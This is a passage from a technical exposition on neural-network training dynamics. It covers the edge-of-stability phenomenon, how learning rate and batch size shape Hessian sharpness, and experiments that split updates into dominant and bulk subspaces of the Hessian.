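Xing and colleagues recorded the weights bouncing between valley walls, which can happen only if the walls are steep enough for a step to overshoot. Researchers can measure this steepness, called sharpness, as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, but a program can find the largest eigenvalue without writing them all out. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, which turns the vector towards the direction of highest curvature. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. Such measurements show that sharpness during training depends closely on the learning rate.

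### The stability limit

In the two-weight trough, each full-batch step multiplied the displacement across the valley by $1 - \eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the curvature. The displacement along any direction shrinks if this factor, computed with the curvature in that direction, is between −1 and 1. For positive curvature, that means $c$ must be below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 40. A curvature of 38 gives a factor of −0.9, so the weights land on the opposite wall, slightly closer to the middle. A curvature of 42 gives −1.1, so they land slightly further away. After 50 steps, the displacement has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size at a curvature of 38 and grown 117-fold at 42.

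If the curvature never changed, a curvature above $2/\eta$ in even one direction would make training diverge. The traditional explanation for successful training was therefore that sharpness stays below this limit throughout.

### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$, a process they call progressive sharpening. It then hovered near that value, at the edge of stability. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

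Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. Sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, with jumps that grew as the formula predicts, until the loss started to rise. Sharpness then dropped below 200, the jumps shrank and the loss came back down. Similar events recurred for the rest of the run. With a learning rate of 0.02, sharpness levelled off at 100, and by step 3,000 three eigenvalues had reached the limit.

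The learning rate therefore sets the level that sharpness reaches. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, copied it when its sharpness reached the limit, and halved the learning rate in the copy. This doubled the limit, and the copy's sharpness rose to the new limit. Meanwhile, the original made faster progress on mislabeled images and on images far from the average of their class, while the copy did better on typical images and those near the boundary between the classes.

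The limit is not exact. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network with full-batch gradient descent at five learning rates. Sharpness typically settled at 0.90 times the limit at the lowest rate and 1.62 times at the highest. With AdaGrad, an optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight, sharpness reached 21 times the corresponding limit. They attribute these differences to the formula's assumption that each step points along the steepest direction, whereas real steps point only partly that way. They then measured the ratio of the loss each step adds through curvature to the loss it removes by going downhill. This ratio was typically no higher than about 1 for any optimizer, and at a ratio of 1 a step leaves the loss unchanged.

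Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that the effect is stronger with larger training sets, deeper networks and larger batches.

### How the oscillation lowers sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) explained in *Self-Stabilization* why runs at the edge do not blow up. Their mechanism needs a surface whose curvature changes from place to place. A simple one with two weights is

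$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_2\,w_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_2$$

The valley floor is the line $w_1 = 0$. It slopes down as $w_2$ increases, but the valley also narrows, because the curvature across it equals $w_2$. Gradient descent updates the weights by

$$w_1 \leftarrow (1 - \eta w_2)\,w_1, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\,(1 - w_1^2)$$

With a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is again 40. While $w_1$ is close to zero, $w_2$ rises by 0.025 per step as the weights move down the floor, so the walls get steeper. Once $w_2$ passes 40, the jumps in $w_1$ begin to grow. When they exceed 1 in size, the second update changes sign and $w_2$ falls, for example by 0.075 per step at $w_1 = \pm 2$. The weights then move back to where the valley is wider. After $w_2$ drops below 40, the jumps shrink, and when they are smaller than 1, the valley starts to narrow again.

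In a real network, let $\bar w$ be the center of the oscillation, $u$ the steepest direction, $x$ the displacement along it and $S$ the sharpness. Near the center, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

The first term is the slope at the center, and the second sends the weights back across the valley. The second term cancels out over time as $x$ alternates between positive and negative, but the third does not, because $x^2$ is positive on both walls. A step against the gradient therefore always includes a small step towards lower sharpness, whose size grows with $x^2$. The usual quadratic approximation of the loss leaves this out because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere.

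### Predicting the averaged path

The exact oscillation is hard to predict, especially when several directions are at the limit together. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore predict the smoothed path. For one oscillating direction, averaging the gradient over time gives a central flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{-2\,\nabla L^\top \nabla S}{\lVert \nabla S \rVert^2}$$

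Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation. They find it by requiring the sharpness to stay constant, so the push towards lower sharpness must cancel the gradient's tendency to raise it. In the narrowing valley, this gives $\sigma^2 = 1$, the size at which $w_2$ stops changing. Progress then ends because that example has no other direction in which the loss can fall. If a third weight had a downward slope of its own, the loss could keep falling while the sharpness stayed at 40.

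Cohen and colleagues tested the theory by starting a central flow from the point where a real run reached the edge and letting both continue. The flow accurately predicted the size of the oscillations and stayed close to the path of the weights. Ordinary gradient flow has no oscillation to hold the sharpness down, so the sharpness rose past the limit and the flow followed a different path. Central flows also predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network, for both gradient descent and RMSProp (Adam without momentum).

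The loss along the central flow falls steadily even when the measured loss rises, because the oscillation adds to the measured loss. This resembles the hidden progress along the river in language-model training, except that here there is no minibatch noise.

The derivation of central flows is informal, so most of the support for them comes from how well they predict real runs. A rival theory, *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026), reaches similar results without fixing the sharpness in advance. It uses three linked equations for the center, direction and size of the oscillation. The size grows when sharpness is above $2/\eta$ and shrinks when it is below, and the equations imply that sharpness settles near this limit. Edge Flow also reproduces the first loss spikes as a run reaches the edge of stability, which the central flow averages away. Marion argues that Edge Flow is easier to simulate, since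 simulating the central flow requires solving a constrained problem at every step.

### Which kind of flatness this rules out

If "flat" means low sharpness, these full-batch runs do nearly the opposite of what the flat-valley picture describes. Sharpness rises until it is about as high as the learning rate allows, then stays there. In the narrowing valley, the walls get steeper as the run moves down the floor. The same trend would explain why Bengio and colleagues saw the curvature term $g^\top H g$ grow more than tenfold during training.

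The results do not rule out a surface that is flat in most directions. In the vision transformer run, only three directions had reached the limit, and the surface has as many directions as the network has weights.

Even without gradient noise, a large learning rate is enough to keep sharpness lower than gradient flow would. An experiment that finds flatter solutions at higher learning rates therefore does not show that noise selects flat minima.

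### Why small batches stay below the limit

With minibatches, sharpness depends on batch size as well as learning rate. Cai, Huang and colleagues recount in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) that Jastrzębski and colleagues had seen SGD visit increasingly sharp regions, up to a maximum that depended on both. In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues argued that training reaches such a point early, after which the choice of learning rate and batch size limits the curvature.

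For small batches, sharpness levels off below $2/\eta$. A loss with two training examples shows one reason:

$$\ell_1 = 30\,w_1^2, \qquad \ell_2 = 30\,w_2^2$$

In a model with two weights and two training examples, the loss on each example has a curvature of 60 along its own weight and zero along the other. The average loss has a curvature of 30 in both directions, so full-batch gradient descent is stable at a learning rate of 0.05. SGD with one example per step is unstable at that learning rate, because on average half of its steps multiply $w_1$ by −2 and the rest leave it unchanged, so $w_1^2$ grows 2.5-fold per step on average. SGD becomes stable only if the curvature of each example's loss falls to 40 or less, which lowers the sharpness of the average loss to 20 or less.

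Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) proposed a measure that captures this, in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*. Their batch sharpness is the curvature of a minibatch's own loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches:

$$S_{\text{batch}} = \mathbb{E}_B\left[\frac{g_B^\top H_B\, g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\right]$$

where $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on minibatch $B$. In the example with two losses, it is 60 when the ordinary sharpness is 30, and it reaches the limit of 40 exactly where SGD becomes unstable. Andreyev and Beneventano found that batch sharpness settles near $2/\eta$ when SGD trains real networks, while ordinary sharpness stays lower. They left open what holds it there.

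Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, answer this by adding noise to the self-stabilization mechanism. The oscillation still needs a certain average size to stop the sharpness from rising. Without noise, it can reach that size only if sharpness gets to the limit and the jumps grow by themselves. With noise, random kicks supply part of the oscillation, so the balance occurs at a lower sharpness. The predicted gap below the limit is

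$$\Delta S = \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise along the steepest direction, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gradient raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the strength of the restoring push.

In the narrowing valley, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a noise variance of 10, the gap is 0.25, so sharpness settles at 39.75. A batch four times smaller raises the variance to 40 and the gap to 1, so sharpness settles at 39. The formula for the noisy parabola gives almost the same answer. At a curvature of 39 and a noise variance of 40, the average squared displacement is about 1.03, close to the value of 1 at which $w_2$ stops changing.

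To test the prediction, Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01 and a limit of 200.

| Network | Full batch | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 207.8 | 207.4 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | not given | 131 |

The theory predicts a gap inversely proportional to the batch size, so halving the batch should double the gap. In the fully connected network, halving the batch multiplied the gap by about 2.4. The experiments support the predicted trend with batch size much better than the exact formula, because the absolute values it predicts depend strongly on how one measures $\alpha$. To compare batch sizes, Liao and colleagues rescaled the predicted gap to match the measured one at a batch size of 50. The derivation also treats the local shape of the surface as constant while the oscillation settles.

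Small batches therefore lead to lower sharpness, as the claim about selection would suggest. Their noise enlarges an oscillation that steadily pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, without any random search among minima.

### The limit in language-model training

AdamW scales the step for each weight by the typical size of its recent gradients. The relevant curvature is therefore that of the loss after the same rescaling. Its largest eigenvalue, the preconditioned sharpness, has its own limit. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give it as

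$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay and $\beta_1$ is the momentum parameter. With the common value $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and little weight decay, this is about $38/\eta$.

Calculating eigenvalues for a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Kalra and colleagues measure critical sharpness instead. They define it as $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the current update direction would raise the loss. Finding $\eta_c$ takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For gradient descent on a quadratic surface, critical sharpness equals the curvature along the gradient, which is at most the ordinary sharpness.

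Critical sharpness also depends on where the weights are in the valley. In the trough used earlier, the sharpness is 100 everywhere. At $(0, 10)$, on the floor, the gradient points along the valley and the critical sharpness is only 0.01. At $(0.1, 10)$, slightly up the wall, it is almost 100. A high critical sharpness is therefore a sign that the updates point largely across the valley.

Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models with AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The rising learning rate during warmup pushed preconditioned sharpness down. Sharpness then stayed at the limit while the rate was constant and increased when the rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same course, but stayed a little below the limit during the constant phase. In published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, they found that progressive sharpening continued throughout training, so language models do not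 reach low curvature by training for longer.

Cai and colleagues checked the limit another way. At a checkpoint, they replaced the loss on each minibatch with its quadratic approximation and continued training on the approximation at several learning rates. If training diverged at a rate only slightly above the real one, the original run was at the edge of stability. In one language model, training on the approximation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

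They repeated this at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. Many checkpoints were at the edge, but there were clear exceptions. With small enough batches, training stayed well inside the limit after the early phase. Cutting the learning rate also moved runs away from the edge, because it raised the limit on sharpness. Sharpness could catch up again after a modest cut, but after a large one the run stayed inside the limit until the end. At a learning rate far above the best one, the estimated limit on the learning rate averaged only about a tenth of the rate in use, and the model ended with a higher loss.

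Cai and colleagues also found some negative curvature throughout training, though after warmup it was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. In a quadratic approximation, the loss falls forever along a direction of negative curvature, so they had to cancel this curvature before they could test the limit. The negative curvature fits poorly with the claim that most training takes place near a minimum, where no direction should curve downward.

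### Evidence that sharpness falls

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, report nearly the reverse of progressive sharpening. They trained LLaMA-2 models with 93 and 170 million weights using AdamW and measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues from the start. Sharpness was extremely low in the untrained network, jumped at the first update, then fell steeply over the early part of training. Meanwhile, slices of the loss along a fixed random direction widened. They also saw the early fall in sharpness in GPT-2, in LLaMA models of up to 530 million weights, and with two other optimizers.

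When Zhou and colleagues cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled as the learning rate reached its peak, and higher peak rates made the spikes worse. They conclude that warmup keeps steps small until the weights have left the sharp region. A higher peak rate needed a proportionally longer warmup over most of the range they tested, but this pattern failed at the highest rate. The spikes also appeared with Muon, a more stable optimizer, so problems specific to AdamW do not explain them.

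Later in training, batch size made the main difference. Zhou and colleagues trained the larger model for 20,480 steps with batch sizes from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. Runs with small batches ended in wider basins, while runs with large batches ended in deeper ones, meaning the loss was lower. But every run had the same number of steps, so the run with the largest batches processed about 160 billion tokens and the run with the smallest about 10 billion. The additional data may explain some of the extra depth.

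They explain the trade-off with a model in which the weights move among several basins until the probability of being in each one stops changing. The probability of basin $i$ is proportional to $e^{-F_i/\tau}$, where

$$F_i = L_i + \frac{\tau}{2}\log\det H_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss at the bottom of the basin and $\tau$ is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The term $\log\det H_i$ is the sum of the logarithms of all the curvatures, so it depends on every direction, not just the steepest.

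Suppose one basin is 0.01 deeper in loss than another but narrower, with a $\log\det H$ that is higher by 20. At $\tau = 0.0005$, the odds under the model are about 22,000 to 1 for the deeper basin. Cutting the batch size to a quarter raises $\tau$ to 0.002, and the odds become about 148 to 1 for the wider basin.

This is the clearest support in these studies for noise selecting flat regions, but it rests on strong assumptions. The probabilities apply only once the weights have had time to visit the basins in the right proportions, and a language model's loss is usually still falling when training ends. The theory also assumes an infinitely small learning rate, which makes $2/\eta$ infinite and removes the edge of stability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

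Their experiments confirm that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters late in training. Dividing the rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or both dividing the rate by 4 and multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. However, SGD would produce the same result if it stayed in a single valley, because the height above the floor in the noisy parabola depends on the same ratio when the learning rate is small.

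Another result from Zhou and colleagues fits a single valley better than a choice between basins. They started several runs with small batches and increased the batch size at different times. For a given increase, the loss curves eventually came together regardless of when the change took place. With about a quarter of the data, a run that started with batches of 0.49 million tokens and ended with 7.8 million reached almost the same loss as one that used the largest batches throughout. If small batches had led the weights into a wide, shallow basin, one might expect the runs that stayed there longer to have more trouble getting out. The researchers say their theory cannot fully explain why the curves come together.

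### When sharpness rises and when it falls

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in initial sharpness. With a learning rate of 0.05, a network that starts with a sharpness of 10 can sharpen until it reaches the stability limit of 40. One that starts at 100 is already unstable, and training can continue only if its sharpness falls. Both networks may end up at the limit, but the first would seem to confirm progressive sharpening and the second to refute it.

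Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, show this systematically. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps, using ten optimizers and learning rates from $10^{-7}$ upwards, and started each network from the same initial weights in every run. At the lowest rates, sharpness fell below its initial value and the loss barely improved. At intermediate rates, sharpness fell at first and then rose past its initial value, and the loss dropped much further. At high rates, sharpness settled at the limit. Progressive sharpening appeared only when sharpness settled above its initial value. When the learning rate was high enough to put the limit below that value, sharpness simply fell.

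Runs at low and intermediate learning rates partly show different stages of the same process. When Lee and Lee plotted sharpness against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the curves for low rates almost coincided. A run with a tiny learning rate failed to sharpen mostly because it had not gone far enough. The stability limit is very high at such rates, so it cannot explain the early fall in sharpness. The loss surface itself must therefore become less sharp at first along the path of steepest descent.

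The early fall that Zhou and colleagues found could therefore have two causes. Some of it may happen at any learning rate, as in the small networks, and the rest may come from the limit falling during warmup. At a tenth of the peak rate, the limit is ten times as high as it will be at the peak, so sharpness that is below the limit early in warmup can exceed it later. The spikes after a very short warmup suggest that the falling limit contributes. Kalra and colleagues describe an early fall followed by a rise as the usual pattern, so the first phase in the LLaMA-2 runs would be the start of that pattern.

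Zhou and colleagues use preconditioned curvature in their stability analysis but plot the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. With AdamW, these two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the ordinary curvature along one weight falls from 100 to 50 while the typical size of its gradient falls from 1 to 0.1. The preconditioned curvature is roughly the ordinary curvature divided by the gradient size, so it rises from 100 to 500. Ordinary sharpness can therefore fall while an AdamW run stays at its edge of stability.

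The widening random slices are also compatible with training at the edge of stability, because the average curvature can fall while a few directions stay at the limit. The difference between batch sizes late in training agrees with the work on SGD, where smaller batches keep sharpness lower. Measuring both ordinary and preconditioned sharpness from the first update, at several warmup lengths, would show how much of the early fall in curvature the stability limit causes.

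## Experiments that remove part of each update

Sharpness is only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The full set of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, shows how many directions are steep and how many are nearly flat. To find out which directions are needed for learning, researchers have split each update into a part along the steep directions and a part along all the others, removed one part, and checked whether the loss still falls.

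### A few steep directions and a great many flat ones

In a trained classifier, a handful of eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, nearly all of which are close to zero. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the number of large eigenvalues roughly matches the number of classes. A small network trained on the ten MNIST digits had ten large eigenvalues. When they relabeled the digits as even or odd, only two remained, so the number depends on the task and not on how many kinds of image there are.

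The dominant subspace contains every movement that combines only the $k$ steepest directions, where $k$ is usually the number of classes. The bulk subspace contains every movement perpendicular to all $k$ of those directions. Any update is the sum of a dominant part and a bulk part.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, attributes the clusters and outliers among the Hessian's eigenvalues to a hidden symmetry. Certain changes to the architecture or the data reveal a nearby reference network with a highly symmetric Hessian, so many of its eigenvalues are equal and many others are zero. Undoing those changes breaks the symmetry and produces the observed clusters and outliers.

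Large language models may look different. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the Hessian spectrum of an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights on Wikipedia text. It reports extremely large negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves steeply downward in some directions. But OpenAI has not published the training data, and the loss on Wikipedia text may differ from the loss that training minimized.

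### The gradient lies mostly in the steep directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured how much of the squared length of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. In a fully connected network on MNIST, and in a convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this fraction started small and soon rose close to 1. They used the gradient over the whole training set, so noise in the measurement does not explain the result. The dominant subspace changed little after about the first 100 steps, whereas the subspace of the next ten directions kept changing.

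They inferred that learning may happen almost entirely in the dominant subspace. To first order, a step against the gradient $g$ lowers the loss by $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$. If nearly all of $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is in the dominant part, a step using only that part should lower the loss by nearly as much. Learning in this subspace would help explain why training works so well, because the loss surface curves upward in all of the subspace's directions, as a convex surface does. It would also count against the flat-valley picture, since the progress would come from the steepest directions.

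Gur-Ari and colleagues had not trained a network this way, and they warned that doing so might change the spectrum or cause the dominant subspace to start moving again.

### Removing one part at a time

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the missing experiment on three small networks:

| Network | Training data | Learning rate | Dominant directions |
|---|---|---|---|
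| Fully connected, 3 layers | 5,000 MNIST digits | 0.01 | 10 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 | 10 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 1,000 film-review sentences | 0.001 | 2 |

They trained each network using SGD with batches of 50 and a squared-error loss. Once the dominant part made up at least 95% of the gradient's length (about 90% of its squared length) on a moving average, they continued from the same weights in three ways: with ordinary SGD, with only the dominant part of each update, or with only the bulk part. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

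With dominant-only updates, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Bulk-only updates reduced the loss about as well as ordinary SGD, even though they left out most of each full update. The dominant-only runs also stalled with cross-entropy loss and in two standard architectures, VGG-11 and ResNet-8.

The switch came well before the end of training. At that point, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network on images and 69% for the transformer on sentences. The division between steep and flat directions therefore matters long before the weights are near a minimum.

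### How most of the gradient can do so little

The two-weight trough, $L = 50\,w_1^2 + 0.005\,w_2^2$, reproduces this result. Suppose the weights are at $(0.01, 10)$, slightly up the wall and far from the minimum.

| | Along $w_1$ (steep) | Along $w_2$ (shallow) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of squared gradient | 99% | 1% |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Share of the loss | 1% | 99% |

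The gradient points almost straight across the valley, but nearly all of the remaining loss can be removed only by moving along the valley. With full-batch steps and a learning rate of 0.015, the first dominant-only step lowers the loss by 0.00375, while a bulk-only step lowers it by 0.00015. It is therefore correct to infer from the gradient that the dominant part matters more for the next step. But dominant-only steps can never remove more than 0.005 in total, so they soon stall at a loss of 0.5. Bulk-only steps are slow but can eventually remove nearly all of the loss along $w_2$.

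Without noise, ten full-batch steps would shrink $w_1$ from 0.01 by a factor of about a thousand, leaving only 0.01% of the squared gradient in the dominant direction. Minibatch noise prevents this. If the noise along $w_1$ has a variance of one third, the formula for the noisy parabola gives a typical displacement of exactly 0.01. The largest part of the gradient then only offsets the noise and produces no net movement along $w_1$. A bulk-only update removes both the gradient and the noise along $w_1$, so the weight stays where it was and does not climb the wall.

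Song and colleagues confirmed that noise causes the alignment. When they switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace quickly fell to nearly zero. When they switched from full-batch gradient descent to SGD instead, it rose just as abruptly. Using smaller batches or adding random noise to full-batch training also increased it.

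At high learning rates, the gradient points across the valley even without noise, because full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability bounces between the valley walls. Training with only the dominant part of each update stalled in this regime too.

### When dominant steps raise the loss

The slow rise under dominant-only updates needs a further explanation, which Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, give for quadratic losses. Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature along direction $i$, $c_i$ the distance from the minimum along it, and $\kappa_i^2$ the variance of the noise. If an update uses only a set of directions $S$, the expected loss falls after the next step exactly when the learning rate is below

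$$\eta_S = \frac{2\sum_{i \in S}\lambda_i^2 c_i^2}{\sum_{i \in S}\lambda_i^3 c_i^2 + \sum_{i \in S}\lambda_i \kappa_i^2}$$

The numerator comes from moving downhill. The denominator contains the two effects that reduce the benefit of a step, overshooting due to curvature and random displacement due to noise.

In the trough at $(0.01, 10)$, with a noise variance of one third along both weights, the learning-rate limit is 0.015 for the dominant direction and about 5.8 for the bulk direction. A dominant-only step at the learning rate of 0.015 therefore leaves the expected loss unchanged. In the interval between the two limits, dominant-only steps raise the loss on average and bulk-only steps lower it. Deng and colleagues prove that this interval exists for almost any degree of alignment when the gap between steep and shallow curvatures is large enough.

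Their theory also predicts that, from a large initial displacement, the gradient first turns away from the dominant subspace as the weights descend the walls, then turns back towards it once noise becomes the main influence. In simulations with 500 weights, 50 of them dominant, the final alignment was closer to 1 when the gap in curvature was wider. When the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is small, the dominant share of the squared gradient settles near the dominant share of the total curvature. In the thousand-weight trough, where one direction has curvature 100 and the other 999 have 0.01, that is about 91%. High alignment can therefore result from the shape of the valley and the noise, without indicating where learning takes place.

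The calculation keeps the curvature fixed, so it cannot explain changes in sharpness.

### Repeating the experiment with other optimizers

Three later studies found the same pattern under different training methods. In local SGD, several workers start from the same weights, take a few steps on their own minibatches and then average their weights. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, used four workers that took five steps each, and projected the averaged movement to keep only its dominant part or only its bulk part. On MNIST, training stalled with only the dominant part and closely followed the ordinary run with only the bulk part. Before averaging, the workers' weights differed mostly along the steep directions, as one would expect if noise were pushing each worker up the valley walls.

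*BSFA* (2025) rescales one part of each update, rather than removing it, after 4,000 steps of SGD. Rescaling the bulk part strongly affected training speed, while rescaling the dominant part mainly affected stability. *AMUSE* (2026) reports a similar result for Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each matrix update roughly equal. Enlarging the bulk part sped up training, and enlarging the dominant part could destabilize it.

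Updates from Adam and from SGD with momentum point much less strongly along the dominant subspace than those from plain SGD. On MNIST, Song and colleagues found that the dominant part made up 50% to 80% of the length of the update with momentum and 5% to 50% with Adam. Both methods still stalled when restricted to that part. Its smaller share may be one reason they train networks faster than plain SGD, because less of each step goes into crossing the valley.

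### Training without the steep directions from the start

If the dominant part contributes so little, discarding it from the first step might allow a higher learning rate. Zakarin and Singh (2025) tried this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*. The table gives the test accuracy of their fully connected network, with ranges covering three sizes of the sample used to estimate the Hessian.

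| Learning rate | Ordinary SGD | Without the top 10 directions | Without the top 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.7% | 38.6–39.0% | 37.6–38.4% |
| 0.05 | 39.7% | 29.0–38.4% | 18.1–35.9% |
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 29.7–40.0% | 19.9–32.5% |

At the lowest rate, the network lost very little accuracy. At higher rates, the results became erratic, and in many runs the loss diverged. Removing more directions usually made this worse.

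Dominant updates do reduce the loss at the very beginning of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched an MNIST network to dominant-only updates at step 30, its loss kept falling until about step 50, and bulk-only updates reduced the loss more slowly at that stage. This fits the trough, where half the loss of a run that starts at $(0.1, 10)$ comes from the steep direction, $w_1$. Yet among the bulk-only runs, those that made the switch within the first 30 steps reached the lowest final training loss. This could not happen in a fixed trough, where bulk-only updates would never remove the loss along $w_1$. In a real network the steep directions turn as the weights move, which presumably lets later bulk updates remove some of that loss.

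Zakarin and Singh traced the instability to rising sharpness. Under ordinary SGD the largest eigenvalues rose and then levelled off, but under bulk-only training they kept growing, as did the length of the gradient. The narrowing valley described earlier explains this, because jumps across the valley push the weights back to where it is wider, and bulk-only updates remove those jumps. Sharpness also grew in directions that had not been removed, and the loss probably diverged when one of these passed the stability limit. At high learning rates, removing the dominant directions altogether clearly does harm, although *DOME* (2025) treats them as a nuisance that can be damped without harming learning.

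### What the steep directions are for

In the MNIST network of Song and colleagues, dominant-only updates lowered the sharpness without reducing the loss, while bulk-only updates raised the sharpness faster than ordinary SGD did. The bulk part of the update seems to move the weights down the valley into narrower ground, and the dominant part seems to move them back towards wider ground.

*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) derives this effect by averaging the gradient over noise in the dominant directions. As in the central flow, the averaging produces a term that lowers sharpness. Adding this term to full-batch gradient descent brought its sharpness closer to that of SGD, which is good evidence for the mechanism because the added term is not random. There is also some support for the prediction that smaller batches have a stronger effect. Liao and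 colleagues measured the noise along the steepest direction and found that, as the batch size shrank, the variance grew slightly faster than in inverse proportion to it.

It is less clear whether the dominant part also improves accuracy on new data. Zakarin and Singh got their best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by giving the dominant part relatively more weight, though some settings that favored the bulk part were competitive. In a preliminary test on the full MNIST dataset, Song and colleagues found that training with only the bulk part did as well on test images as ordinary SGD.

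### A different subspace with the same name

Belrose and Scherlis (2024) appear to find the opposite in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*. They report that SGD makes no progress when they confine it to what they call the bulk, and trains about as well as usual when they exclude the bulk.

Belrose and Scherlis define the bulk differently. They treat the whole training run as a function from initial weights to final weights and compute its matrix of derivatives, the training Jacobian, which shows how a small change to the initial weights affects the final ones. The matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different directions. For a network with 4,810 weights trained on small images of digits, about 3,000 singular values were almost exactly 1. Along those directions, which they call the bulk, a change made before training remained nearly unaltered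 afterward. Moving the trained weights along the bulk hardly affected predictions on test digits, although it did affect predictions on images of random noise.

The trough shows how the two definitions of the bulk differ. After 20,000 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.015, a small initial change to $w_2$ has shrunk to 5% of its size. This weight belongs to the bulk that Song and colleagues studied, because its curvature is low, but not to the bulk in the Jacobian study, because training shrinks changes to it. A third weight with no effect on the loss would belong to both, because training would never change it. Training would fail if the optimizer could change only this third weight, but would succeed if it could also change $w_2$.

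With ten dominant directions, the bulk as Song and colleagues define it would contain the other 4,800 of this network's 4,810 directions, including many that have no effect and others that slope gently downward. The Jacobian study isolates the directions that have no effect, so its results are compatible with theirs. The results also show that the weights barely move along most of the flat directions, so if SGD is exploring a flat region, it leaves most of that region unexplored.

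### Drift along the valley

The projection experiments support one part of the flat-valley picture, that most of training's progress happens in directions of low curvature. They don't show that this progress comes from exploration, because bulk-only training would work equally well if the weights just moved down a gentle slope, as $w_2$ does in the trough.

Song and colleagues also found evidence that SGD slides downhill rather than exploring at random. They ran SGD and full-batch gradient descent on MNIST for 40,000 steps, starting from the same weights and using the same small learning rate. The two runs stayed much closer to each other than to their starting point. Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, so random exploration can have had little to do with where the SGD run went.

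The second measurement is of how momentum changes the effective learning rate in each subspace. With the usual setting of 0.9, each update adds up past gradients multiplied by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and these multipliers sum to 10. A gradient that keeps pointing the same way is therefore amplified tenfold, while one that keeps reversing mostly cancels out. In full-batch training on MNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, momentum raised the effective learning rate to 0.1005 in the bulk subspace and lowered it to 0.0012 in the dominant subspace. The bulk part of the gradient must therefore have kept nearly the same direction for dozens of steps at a time.

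Both results come from small networks, and the first also depends on a small learning rate. With a larger learning rate, noise can send runs to different places. Im and colleagues had already found that changing the optimizer partway through a run led to a different solution.

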